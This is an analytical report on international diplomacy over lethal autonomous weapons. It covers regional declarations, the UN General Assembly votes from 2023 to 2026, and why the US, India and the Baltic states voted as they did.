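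The ASEAN Regional Forum, the region's main official forum on security, brings the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) together with the larger powers around it. At the forum's 2024 disarmament meeting in Honolulu, the Sri Lankan co-chair, Dayani Mendis, advocated guidelines on autonomous weapons (ASEAN Regional Forum's *15th ARF Inter-Sessional Meeting on Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025)). The subject was on the agenda again in Manila on 13 and 14 April 2026, when the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand co-chaired and Kmentt spoke.

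Little of this appeared in the ministers' July texts. Foreign ministers undertook in the ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (2026) to "promote cooperation" on emerging technologies, including autonomous weapons, in relation to the Geneva expert group's work. The plan is voluntary, and the ministers did not call for a treaty. The chair's July statement lists the April meeting among the year's activities, but its disarmament paragraphs cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (ASEAN Regional Forum (2026)). The ministers also noted that many of the forum's meetings still had no final summary report.

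The forum's membership explains much of the difference. Docherty and Wareham named ten countries as examples of heavy investors in military AI for autonomous weapons. Six take part in the forum: Australia, China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States. None of the ten is in Latin America, the Caribbean or West Africa. Because the forum decides by consensus, any of the six could have stopped a call for a treaty.

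ASEAN itself would be a more promising group. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, supports an ASEAN agreement. It argues that Southeast Asian armed forces will import the makers' doctrine along with the weapons, through software and training courses, and that agreed limits would let them keep control of how fast a confrontation at sea escalates. But ASEAN also works by consensus, and some of its members may already own weapons that an agreement would restrict. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that existing weapons may fit the expert group's working definition.

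### What a small foreign ministry gains

The only published figures on Caribbean participation in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons seem to come from Michael Jones, the head of IMPACS. In July 2023 he told a workshop in Port of Spain that four Caribbean states were parties to the CCW, and that only one Caribbean party and one Caribbean observer had attended the talks since they began in 2014. "Hence, our voices are not heard," he said, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Caricom to discuss risks of lethal autonomous weapons*. The workshop was meant to persuade more states to join the convention. Five Caribbean Community states now belong, so if Jones counted correctly, one has joined since.

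Since 2006, the convention has had a sponsorship programme in which donor states pay for travel and lodging so that delegates from poorer countries can attend meetings in Geneva. There seems to be no public record of how many Caribbean or Pacific delegates it has brought to the talks on autonomous weapons. Sponsorship lets an official attend for a week, but it does not pay for the months of reading needed to propose an amendment or for a colleague to cover the official's other work at home.

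A regional declaration provides some of that preparation. An official who also covers nuclear weapons, small arms and landmines can spend two days in a nearby capital with lawyers, engineers and the ICRC, and return with wording that neighbouring states have accepted. When autonomous weapons come up in New York, the official can quote the declaration without asking for new instructions.

Governments can also make joint statements through a single speaker. On 2 October 2023, less than four weeks after the Port of Spain conference, Jamaica's ambassador addressed the First Committee for fourteen Caribbean states (Wallace, 2023, in *First Committee General Debate*). The Caribbean Community gave another joint speech in 2025 (CARICOM). These speeches have to cover the whole disarmament agenda, so they leave little room for any one type of weapon.

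Regional declarations most benefit states outside the CCW. The General Assembly's informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to every member, included a separate session on regional and global conferences (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan, who by then chaired the First Committee, spoke in the opening session. She had presented the Belén Communiqué in 2023 and spoken at the Port of Spain conference.

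Pooling can also lead a state to endorse commitments that its defence ministry has never considered, because a ministry without the staff to study autonomous weapons does not have the staff to check a draft declaration either.

### Tracing the phrases

In October 2025, twenty-one states put forward the UN General Assembly draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Comparing it with the regional texts shows which of their ideas it included.

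| Idea | Regional texts | 2025 draft resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part treaty | "Prohibitions and regulations" in all three | Present, but as the Secretary-General's view |
| Spread to armed groups | Caribbean and Freetown | "Proliferation, including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" |
| Help for poorer states to take part | Caribbean | "Effective, equitable and meaningful participation" |
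| Meaningful human control | All three | Absent; "the role of humans in the use of force" instead |
| Digital dehumanisation | Caribbean and Freetown | Absent |
| Discrimination, policing and borders | Caribbean | Absent |

The phrase "prohibitions and regulations" recurs from Belén to Port of Spain, Freetown and New York, but it predates the Belén text. According to the Freetown text, the African Group, which speaks for African states at the UN, had called for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations in 2021. The ICRC took a similar position that year. The regional texts probably helped to make the phrase common.

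The worry about armed groups also has an older source. In its 2019 guiding principles, the Geneva expert group told states to consider the risk that terrorists would acquire such weapons. The passage on poorer states' participation is quite close in substance to the Caribbean request. However, UN resolutions on technology often use similar words, and the sponsors wrote of capacity-building, not money.

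The 2025 draft leaves out the term "meaningful human control". The sponsors may have omitted it to avoid losing votes, since governments dispute what it would require. The draft still ties the role of humans to "responsibility and accountability", much as governments at Belén had linked human control to accountability and state responsibility, but it no longer includes any standard for how much control a person must have.

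### Did campaign groups write the declarations?

Campaigners were close to all of these meetings and may have influenced the wording that governments signed. Shortly before the Belén conference, Stop Killer Robots held its own international meeting. Costa Rica's vice-minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told its closing session that "we cannot wait any longer", according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

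At the governments' conference that followed, *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (Docherty, 2023) concentrated on weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control. Six months later, with the Stop Killer Robots campaign among the organisers, the Caribbean governments asked for bans on much the same two types. The phrase "digital dehumanisation" was the campaign's too. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which works with the campaign, describes how Stop Killer Robots adopted it to frame its concerns.

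Yet campaigners did not get the same result everywhere. The governments at Belén heard Docherty's case against weapons that target people but did not include a ban on them in their call for a treaty. The governments at Freetown, where Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, spoke on a panel, also left it out (Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*). Only the text from Port of Spain, where campaigners helped to organise the conference, includes the ban. This suggests that organising a meeting gives more influence over the text than speaking at it. But the ICRC, which had sought the same ban for two years, also addressed the Port of Spain conference and may have influenced the wording as much as the campaigners did.

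Governments and their agencies contributed other parts of the texts. Jones had raised the issue of gangs and terrorists at the July workshop, two months before the declaration, and the UN's disarmament office also took part. In West Africa, Sierra Leone's mission in Geneva briefed the region's ambassadors thirteen days before the Freetown conference (AYV News' *Freetown to host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024)).

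A government can sincerely hold a position that outsiders helped draft, and a ministry with one disarmament official has few other ways to get a draft. What governments do afterwards is a better test of sincerity. Costa Rica has kept its position but changed the wording. All four governments that hosted the regional conferences, including the Philippines, sponsored the next year's draft resolution (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024)).

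The Caribbean record is more mixed. According to Stop Killer Robots, Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados and Belize co-sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in the months after the Port of Spain conference. No CARICOM member was among the twenty-one original sponsors of the 2025 draft, although governments can add their names later.

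## The General Assembly resolutions and votes, 2023 to 2026

In the UN General Assembly, a small state can put a text before every government, including those that build autonomous weapons, whereas a regional declaration represents only the governments that join it. Austria and a group of mostly small and middle-sized states have introduced a resolution there every autumn since 2023. The Assembly has adopted three of them, each with more than 150 votes in favour, and its First Committee approved a fourth in October 2026.

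### Committee counts and plenary counts

The same states vote twice on each text, first in the First Committee in the autumn and then in the full Assembly (the plenary) in December. The two counts usually differ and are easily confused. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) | 78/241 |
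| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) | 79/62 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) | 80/57 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour (October) | No published count | None yet |

The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The plenary usually takes up the committee's texts in early December, and there seems to be no public record yet of a plenary vote this year.

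Support for the resolutions has stayed between 90 and 93 per cent of the votes cast in all six complete counts. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, points out that the 2024 plenary total was up from 152 the year before. But only 167 states recorded a vote in the 2023 plenary, held three days before Christmas, against 184 in 2024. The committee count fell over the same period.

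Most of the changes in the vote between committee and plenary come from absences, because small missions in New York cannot staff every meeting. According to the forum post, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada accounted for the five extra votes in favour in the 2024 plenary. An absence is therefore very weak evidence of a government's opinion.

### 2023: a request for views

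The Assembly had never voted on autonomous weapons before November 2023. A year earlier, 70 states had made a joint statement on the subject in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots.

In the first resolution, the Assembly only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. Some speakers wanted more. After the committee vote, Egypt's representative argued that an algorithm must never have full control over decisions to kill or harm people (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023), but the resolution contained no such rule.

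On 5 October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly urged governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026, according to Computer Weekly (2023). This gave campaigners a deadline to quote, but only states can open treaty negotiations, and the General Assembly did not adopt the deadline.

The Secretary-General's report appeared in August 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) counts 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some of which wrote jointly, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. About half as many countries submitted views as had voted for the resolution requesting them. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that many of these countries complained that the expert group in Geneva had made no notable progress after years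 of talks.

### 2024: two days of talks in New York

The Assembly's second resolution called for informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC and civil society. Delegates were to discuss the whole range of views in the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the expert group had not covered in detail. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes the consultations as the first talks to include all states.

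The sponsors had wanted more than they got. Alexander Kmentt, then head of disarmament at Austria's foreign ministry, told Klare he regretted that the final text allowed only two days of talks and did not focus more explicitly on drafting international rules. He saw the New York talks as adding to the work in Geneva and wanted the Assembly to build momentum for a treaty. The two-day limit probably reassured governments that feared a rival to the CCW, where any one of them can block a text.

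Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That is about half the UN's membership and well short of the 166 states that had voted to hold the consultations, but more than the 91 parties and observers at the CCW's annual meeting that November. States outside the convention could also speak in New York on equal terms. However, the meeting had no mandate to negotiate, so no state had to defend or accept a proposed rule.

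### 2025: a firmer call with no date

The third resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, is firmer than the first two in some places and weaker in others.

The Assembly described the danger in stronger terms in 2025. It wrote of "international peace and security", the phrase the UN Charter uses for the Security Council's main responsibility, whereas in 2024 it had been concerned about "global security and regional and international stability". For the first time, it also called directly on the parties to the CCW, a smaller group of states, to work towards completing the expert group's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

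The Assembly softened the resolution mainly through omissions. It set no date for the negotiations. It noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument but not his 2026 deadline, and it added his remark that the work in Geneva was "moving in the right direction". A government that opposes a treaty could quote that remark as a reason to let the CCW continue as it is. The Assembly also ordered no second round of consultations and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", without specifying where or when. Stop Killer Robots found the result extremely disappointing because it did not reflect what the coalition sees as the majority's wish to start negotiating at once.

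The voting record gives some idea of how much of this was done to win votes, because any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph before the committee votes on the whole. In 2025 the committee held eleven such votes, all listed in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The paragraph calling for the elements to be completed drew 135 votes in favour, 5 against and 13 abstentions. Eight states that supported the resolution as a whole abstained on that paragraph: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. Another fifteen supporters did not vote on it.

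A date or a mandate to negotiate would surely have lost the resolution more votes than that. Yet losing eight or even thirty supporters would have left a large majority, and the Assembly can pass a disarmament resolution with far fewer than 156 votes. The sponsors seem to have preferred a larger majority that included countries such as India and Japan to a stronger request. That choice is defensible if the aim is to influence talks that run by consensus, since reluctant states could more easily dismiss a smaller majority.

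No delegation asked for a separate vote on the paragraph about the role of humans in the use of force. The sponsors had dropped the phrase "meaningful human control", and apparently no delegation thought the new wording worth opposing.

### Small sponsors

Eleven states led the 2025 draft: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Ten more, including Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, San Marino and Tonga, joined as sponsors before it was submitted. Another ten did so in the committee, among them Barbados, Trinidad and Tobago, Vanuatu and the State of Palestine, which is an observer and cannot vote.

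Kiribati, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Tonga together have little more than 300,000 people. Sponsoring a resolution requires almost nothing of such a state and is one of the few ways it can visibly take part. Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu are also outside the CCW, so they sponsored a request to a body in which they have no say. Sierra Leone has a more substantial role. It hosted the Freetown conference, has been a sponsor since the first resolution, and has experience of hosting a large UN mission from its own civil war.

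Belgium is the only member of NATO among the 31 sponsors. Many other NATO governments chose instead to sponsor a separate resolution on military uses of AI, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, which the committee approved on the same day by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Poland and Türkiye sponsored the military AI text and China voted for it, but all three abstained on the one about autonomous weapons. These three governments evidently do not mind the UN discussing military AI but object to something in the narrower text, perhaps the prospect of a treaty on a particular kind of weapon.

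Cabo Verde, Tonga and Venezuela sponsored the resolution but have no recorded vote on it in the committee. Venezuela appears to have lost its vote over unpaid UN dues, and the other two may have had no delegate in the room.

The UN library's entry for the adopted General Assembly resolution lists China and Russia among twelve "additional sponsors", which is almost certainly a cataloguing error. Russia voted against the text in committee, and China and Nicaragua, which is also on the list, abstained. Five of the twelve (Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela) were already sponsors. The note also refers to the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, but the vote on autonomous weapons took place at the 52nd. The names probably belong to another resolution from the earlier meeting. The General Assembly's record for the committee draft matches the committee's list of sponsors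 and is safer to cite.

### The United States changes its vote

The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, although it did not want a treaty then either. It preferred voluntary guidelines and wanted the subject to stay in the CCW. The resolutions' requests for a report and a two-day meeting did not threaten that position.

In November 2025 it voted against, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The paragraph votes show where it disagreed.

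The United States voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs. It agreed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, that these weapons might set off an arms race, and that states should hold further exchanges. It voted against the other four, which noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, recalled his report and the New York consultations, asked the CCW parties to complete the elements, and put the subject on the Assembly's next agenda. It was the only state to vote against the paragraph about the report and the consultations.

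The United States accepted much of the description of the problem but rejected the process for dealing with it. Russia did not vote for any of the eleven paragraphs, and China abstained on all of them.

The United States explained its position most clearly on the military AI resolution, which it had also supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the delegation's fear of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The article connects this to President Donald Trump's view of AI as a race the United States must win. The same reasoning fits the pattern of the paragraph votes on autonomous weapons, but applying it there is an inference, since the delegation may have had other objections to a text about weapons.

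The change in the resolution itself was its call to complete the elements with a view to negotiations. An American government like the previous one might have abstained on that paragraph and still voted for the whole resolution, as Japan and South Korea did. The vote against the agenda item is harder to explain by the wording, because the Assembly had also put the subject on its next agenda in 2023, and the United States voted in favour then.

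### How the troop contributors voted

The ten countries below supply more than half of the UN's soldiers and police. Their order changes from month to month, and Tanzania is close behind the tenth. The middle column lists any vote against or abstention in 2023 and 2024, when each country voted the same way in committee and plenary. The last two columns give the committee votes of November 2025.

| Country | Against or abstaining, 2023 and 2024 | 2025 resolution as a whole | 2025 call to complete the elements |
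|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | None | In favour | Abstained |
| Rwanda | None | In favour | No vote recorded |
| Bangladesh | None | In favour | In favour |
| India | Against, then abstained | In favour | Abstained |
| Indonesia | None | In favour | In favour |
| Pakistan | None | In favour | In favour |
| Ghana | None | In favour | In favour |
| China | Abstained both years | Abstained | Abstained |
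| Morocco | None | In favour | In favour |
| Ethiopia | None | In favour | In favour |

Nine of the ten supported the 2025 resolution, and none has voted against one of these resolutions since India did in 2023. Their interests differ, though. China builds autonomous weapons on a large scale and sends fewer than 2,000 peacekeepers, while Bangladesh and Nepal make none and each send several thousand peacekeepers.

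India is the most interesting case because it changed its position, voting against the first resolution, abstaining on the second and voting for the third. Six months before the third vote, it had used Harop loitering munitions against Pakistan. India buys and builds such weapons, so its change of vote is evidence that a norm is gaining ground.

However, the text had also moved towards India's position. India has long insisted that the CCW is the proper forum, and in 2025 the sponsors praised the expert group's progress and dropped the New York consultations. India still abstained on the paragraph about negotiations and on the one affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The simplest reading is that the sponsors made the resolution acceptable to India. That is useful for the sponsors, but it shows little about India's willingness to accept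 limits.

Nepal abstained on the call to complete the elements, which is odd for a country with so many soldiers at risk, but supported the other ten paragraphs. Nepal is outside the CCW and may not have wanted to instruct a body it does not belong to, but Ethiopia, Ghana and Indonesia are also outside it and voted for the call.

Drone attacks on peacekeepers probably do not explain any of this. In 2025, the committee voted five weeks before the Kadugli attack and the plenary twelve days before it. The October 2026 vote was the first since the attack. Among the countries with UN missions or recent drone wars, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lebanon, Libya and Sudan all voted in favour in 2025, while the Central African Republic and South Sudan recorded no vote in committee.

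None of the ten sponsored the 2025 text either. It does not mention peacekeepers, although the Assembly expressed concern about humanitarian crises and about the weapons reaching armed groups. A contributor that sponsored the draft could have asked for one sentence about UN personnel. That sentence would have been hard to oppose, and Bangladesh could have quoted it after Kadugli.

### Thirteen states and three-fifths of military spending

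Thirteen states, about 8 per cent of those taking part, voted against the 2025 text or abstained in committee. Together they account for most of the world's military spending, which came to about $2.7 trillion in 2024. The shares below use the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for that year.

| State | Vote in committee, 2025 | Share of world military spending (%) |
|---|---|---|
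| United States | Against | 36.7 |
| Russia | Against | 5.5 |
| Israel | Against | 1.7 |
| Belarus | Against | Under 0.1 |
| North Korea | Against | No estimate |
| China | Abstained | 11.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | 3.0 |
| Poland | Abstained | 1.4 |
| Türkiye | Abstained | 0.9 |
| Iran | Abstained | 0.3 |
| Argentina, Burundi and Nicaragua | Abstained | Under 0.3 together |

The five states that voted against in 2025 account for about 44 per cent and the eight that abstained for about 17, roughly 61 per cent in all. On the same figures, the states that voted against or abstained in 2023 and 2024 held between a quarter and a third. The vote count hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and the United States accounts for nearly all the difference in share.

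A larger group of states resisted the paragraph on completing the elements. The group included India, Japan and South Korea and accounted for about two-thirds of world military spending.

Military spending is a crude measure of who makes autonomous weapons. Most of it goes on salaries, ships and nuclear forces, and a drone that picks its own targets may cost less than a car. Ukraine, with 2.4 per cent of world military spending, has probably used more automated guidance in battle than any country on the list except Russia, and it recorded no vote in committee. Azerbaijan, which used loitering munitions successfully in 2020, also recorded no vote, though it voted for the military AI text the same day.

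Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, which all make weapons, also voted for the resolution as a whole, so the vote did not divide armed states from unarmed ones. The split was between the governments with the most to lose from limits and a large, loose group that includes several of their closest allies.

### Do such majorities shape norms?

These resolutions are not binding, and the largest builders of autonomous weapons voted no or stayed out. Critics usually raise both points, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia either unless they joined it. The votes matter if they change what governments think they can do without embarrassment.

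International lawyers can assess these resolutions with a test the International Court of Justice used in 1996, when it considered a long series of Assembly resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The court accepted that resolutions, though not binding, can be evidence that states regard something as law. It examined the content of the nuclear resolutions and how the Assembly had adopted them, and found that they fell short, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. In an earlier case, the court had also asked whether a supposed rule had the support of the states whose interests it specially affected.

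The autonomous weapons resolutions have wide support but are otherwise weak evidence of a legal rule. Few states vote against them, but the specially affected states include the United States, Russia, Israel and China. Their content is a bigger difficulty. The nuclear resolutions declared a rule, whereas the Assembly has not declared any autonomous weapon illegal that was not illegal already, so the majority's votes cannot be evidence of a new rule.

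In 2025 the Assembly affirmed that international human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside the laws of war. The committee approved that paragraph by 140 votes to none, with 9 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. Human rights law also governs policing and border control, two areas of concern to the Caribbean governments. If a police force uses an autonomous weapon, lawyers for the victims could cite the paragraph, though human rights law would apply without it.

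Supporters can also point to effects that do not depend on law. Without the first resolution there would have been no report from the Secretary-General, and without the second no meeting at which 96 states could speak. Governments that had never had a policy on autonomous weapons have needed one, at least to tell their delegates how to vote. Kmentt's argument for raising the subject on the political agenda rests on these effects, and it seems right, though limited.

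The American reversal is the strongest evidence against the view that the votes reflect a norm. If they did, a state that left the majority should face consequences. The United States voted with the majority twice, then left it after a change of government and a modest change in the text, and there is little sign that it faced any. Other governments could conclude that they can do the same.

The votes are also a poor measure of progress because the Assembly votes on a different text each year. A rising count on a weaker resolution may mean less agreement than a falling count on a stronger one. To learn whether opinion had shifted, the sponsors would have to put the same demanding wording to a vote two years in a row, but so far they have changed the wording instead.

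In August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In a video message in November, he again urged the more than 120 states at the CCW's review conference to move towards a binding instrument, as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. He had the support of three Assembly resolutions and the October vote, but opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). His deadline and his term of office both end this month.

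A statement from September 2025 may be a better measure of commitment than the 163 votes. In it, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to begin negotiations based on the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots. That is about a quarter of the number that voted for the resolution two months later. Some of the others would no doubt join if talks began, and many small states had no delegate in Geneva to add their name. But none of the three adopted resolutions required governments to say whether they would negotiate without the states that refuse, and nobody knows how many of the 163 would.

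## Small states that abstained or voted against

Most governments outside these majorities have large or heavily armed forces, but several small states have also abstained or voted against. Almost none seems to have publicly explained why. The main evidence for their reasons is therefore how each one voted from year to year and whether its vote changed when the text did.

The table's lists of opponents and abstainers come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) for the first resolution, a later Human Rights Watch release (2024) for the second, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for the third. The other entries come from the UN General Assembly's roll calls. Where only a list of opponents and abstainers is available, "for or absent" means a state was not on it.

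| State | Plenary, 2023 | Plenary, 2024 | Committee, 2025 | Plenary, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania | For or absent | Abstained | For | For or absent |
| Poland | For or absent | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Ukraine | For or absent | Abstained | No vote recorded | For or absent |
| Fiji | For or absent | Abstained | For | For or absent |
| Mali | Against | For | For | For or absent |
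| Niger | Abstained | For | For | For or absent |
| Madagascar | Abstained | For | No vote recorded | For or absent |
| South Sudan | Abstained | For or absent | No vote recorded | For or absent |
| Burundi | For or absent | For or absent | Abstained | Against |

There seems to be no public country-by-country list yet for the committee vote of October 2026.

### Why did the Baltic states abstain in 2024?

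Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not oppose the first resolution, abstained on the second in 2024 and voted for the third in committee in 2025. Human Rights Watch said that many of the states that opposed or abstained in 2024 had invested heavily in military AI. That may fit Estonia, but the Baltic states' investments did not shrink in 2025, when they voted in favour.

None of the three Baltic states explained its vote individually. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists ten explanations of vote on the 2024 text, including one the United States gave for a group of states that the list does not name. The Baltic states may have belonged to that group, but the United States voted in favour.

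The most likely reason is the New York consultations. In 2023 the Assembly only asked for a report, in 2024 it set up talks outside the CCW, and in 2025 it dropped them. Votes on individual paragraphs support this explanation. In committee in 2024, five consecutive paragraphs, very probably the ones on the consultations, drew between 18 and 20 abstentions each, while the whole text drew 13. Only one other paragraph drew more than 12.

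In 2025 Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted for the text as a whole but abstained on the paragraphs about the Secretary-General's treaty calls, the New York consultations and the CCW elements. Estonia voted for all three paragraphs, so the Baltic states did not share a single position.

India also came to support the text in 2025, and it did give a reason. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns and repeated its preference for the CCW. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 text "a modest approach" that tried to show support for the expert group. The Baltic governments may have reasoned as India did, but that is an inference from the timing.

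Pressure from Washington is a poor explanation for the Baltic states' votes. They abstained on the 2024 text, which the United States voted for, and supported the 2025 text, which it voted against. Sympathy with Moscow is an even less likely explanation. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) also objected that the Assembly was undermining the expert group, but Russia still voted against the 2025 text after the sponsors had dropped the New York talks.

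In 2018 Estonia and Finland argued in a working paper for the expert group in Geneva that existing law does not forbid armed forces to delegate tasks to autonomous weapons. They said the law requires as much human control as a commander needs to use a weapon lawfully. A government that holds this view will probably see less need for a treaty than Austria or Costa Rica does.

### A small army beside a large one

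A small state's best argument against limits on autonomous weapons is that the weapons could make up for a lack of soldiers. The three Baltic states together have about six million people. Russia has more than 140 million, and in 2024 it set the size of its active forces at 1.5 million.

A piloted drone needs a trained pilot for every flight. Suppose an Estonian brigade has 300 pilots and each flight takes half an hour, including preparation. The brigade can launch 600 drones an hour, and fewer as it loses pilots. If one person could instead launch ten munitions at a time, giving each a type of target and an area, the same 300 people could launch 6,000 an hour. Jamming would also disrupt these munitions less.

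A simple model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester assumes that every soldier can fire at every enemy. Fighting strength then grows with the square of the number of soldiers, so a small army outnumbered three to one must be nine times as effective per soldier to match its enemy. Better training will not achieve that, but a tenfold increase in the number of munitions each soldier can launch might.

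Russia has voted against every resolution so far and would very probably stay outside a treaty banning autonomous weapons. If Estonia accepted the ban and the weapons made each Russian soldier ten times as effective, Estonian soldiers would have to be ninety times as effective as Russian soldiers had been before.

Real battles are much more complicated than this model, and the argument has a weakness even within the model. If both armies have the weapons, both multiply their strength by ten, and Estonia again needs to be nine times as effective. Autonomy helps the smaller side only while that side has more autonomous weapons or uses them better.

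Production then matters more than people. At 6,000 launches an hour, a stock of 50,000 munitions would last about eight hours. President Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and factories in the Baltic states would be within range of Russian missiles. A small country would very likely lose a long production race.

However, it might not have to run one. A stock of 150,000 simple munitions at €1,000 each would cost €150 million, about 6 per cent of Estonia's defence budget of roughly €2.4 billion for 2026. Munitions that can find their own targets would cost more, but the order of magnitude is affordable. A NATO member mainly needs to hold out until its allies arrive, so the size of its stock on the first day matters more than its output in the second year. The argument for autonomy therefore seems fairly strong for the first weeks of a war in the Baltic, but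 it is much weaker for a small state facing a long war without allies.

### What limits would take away

The argument also assumes a complete ban, but most treaty proposals take the two-tier approach. The table applies the ICRC's proposals, which are among the strictest, to four things a Baltic army might want to do.

| Use | Under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|
| Automatic guns that shoot down drones over an empty training area | Allowed, with a supervisor who can switch them off |
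| Munitions that hunt tanks in an evacuated border strip | Allowed, with limits on time, area and number of attacks |
| The same munitions in a town where people still live | Not allowed |
| Munitions that search for infantry | Banned |

The first two uses are probably the most valuable to a defender facing a large armoured force. The third would mostly endanger the defender's own citizens, since the war would be on Baltic territory. A Baltic army would mainly lose the ability to use autonomous weapons against infantry. That ability matters more now that soldiers in Ukraine often attack on foot or on motorcycles.

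The ICRC's other proposed ban, on weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, might limit small states' defences more. A munition that uses machine learning to recognise tanks could behave unpredictably in snow or smoke, or when it encounters a tractor. Whether it was allowed would depend on the treaty's test for predictability, so small states with exposed borders have good reason to help write that test.

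### Leaving the mine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have already abandoned one weapons ban that Russia never accepted, the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which they joined between 2003 and 2005. On 18 March 2025 their defence ministers and Poland's jointly recommended leaving it because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. The three parliaments agreed that spring, and the governments notified the UN on 27 June. On 27 December 2025 they became the first states to leave the treaty, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Lithuania had also left the treaty against cluster munitions in March 2025, while Estonia and Latvia had never joined it.

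The terms of the mine treaty gave them a reason to withdraw quickly rather than wait for an invasion. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over.

Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said at the time that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines. Estonia therefore accepted criticism from many of its partners just to keep the option open. If it takes the same view of autonomous weapons, it will resist any treaty that permanently rules out a weapon, even one it does not intend to use.

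Under the ICRC's definition, anti-personnel mines are autonomous weapons that target people, so governments that have just recovered the right to lay them are unlikely to accept a ban on all such weapons. Negotiators could exclude mines because other treaties already cover them, but the Baltic states might still ask why a weapon triggered by software should be illegal when one triggered by a pressure plate is not.

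General support for the mine treaty has weakened a little. The Assembly's yearly resolution on it passed by 172 votes to 1 with 14 abstentions in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will, and by 159 to 1 with 19 abstentions in December 2025, according to the United Nations. Absences may account for part of the fall in yes votes.

The Baltic states kept the mine ban for about twenty years while Russia stayed outside it, and they voted for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons a little over four months after giving notice that they would leave the ban. Their withdrawals therefore don't show that they reject rules on weapons in general. But the resolution did not bind them, so the withdrawals are better evidence than the vote of how they would treat a binding rule when they are under threat.

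### Robots from Tallinn

Estonia is less dependent on foreign makers than most small states. Milrem Robotics, a company in Tallinn, makes the THeMIS, an uncrewed tracked vehicle that can carry supplies, wounded soldiers or a weapon. Estonian troops tried it in Mali in 2019, and Ukraine has used it in the current war. The vehicle can follow a route by itself, but a person controls its weapon, so it is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. EDGE, a state-owned arms group from the United Arab Emirates, bought a majority stake in Milrem in 2023.

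Other Baltic firms work on defence against drones, where people have the least time to react. Frankenburg Technologies in Estonia is developing a small, cheap anti-drone missile, and Origin Robotics in Latvia makes an interceptor drone. In May 2024 the three Baltic states, Finland, Norway and Poland announced plans for a "drone wall", a chain of sensors, drones and counter-drone systems along their eastern borders. The most automated part of such a system would shoot at other machines, and most treaty proposals would permit that.

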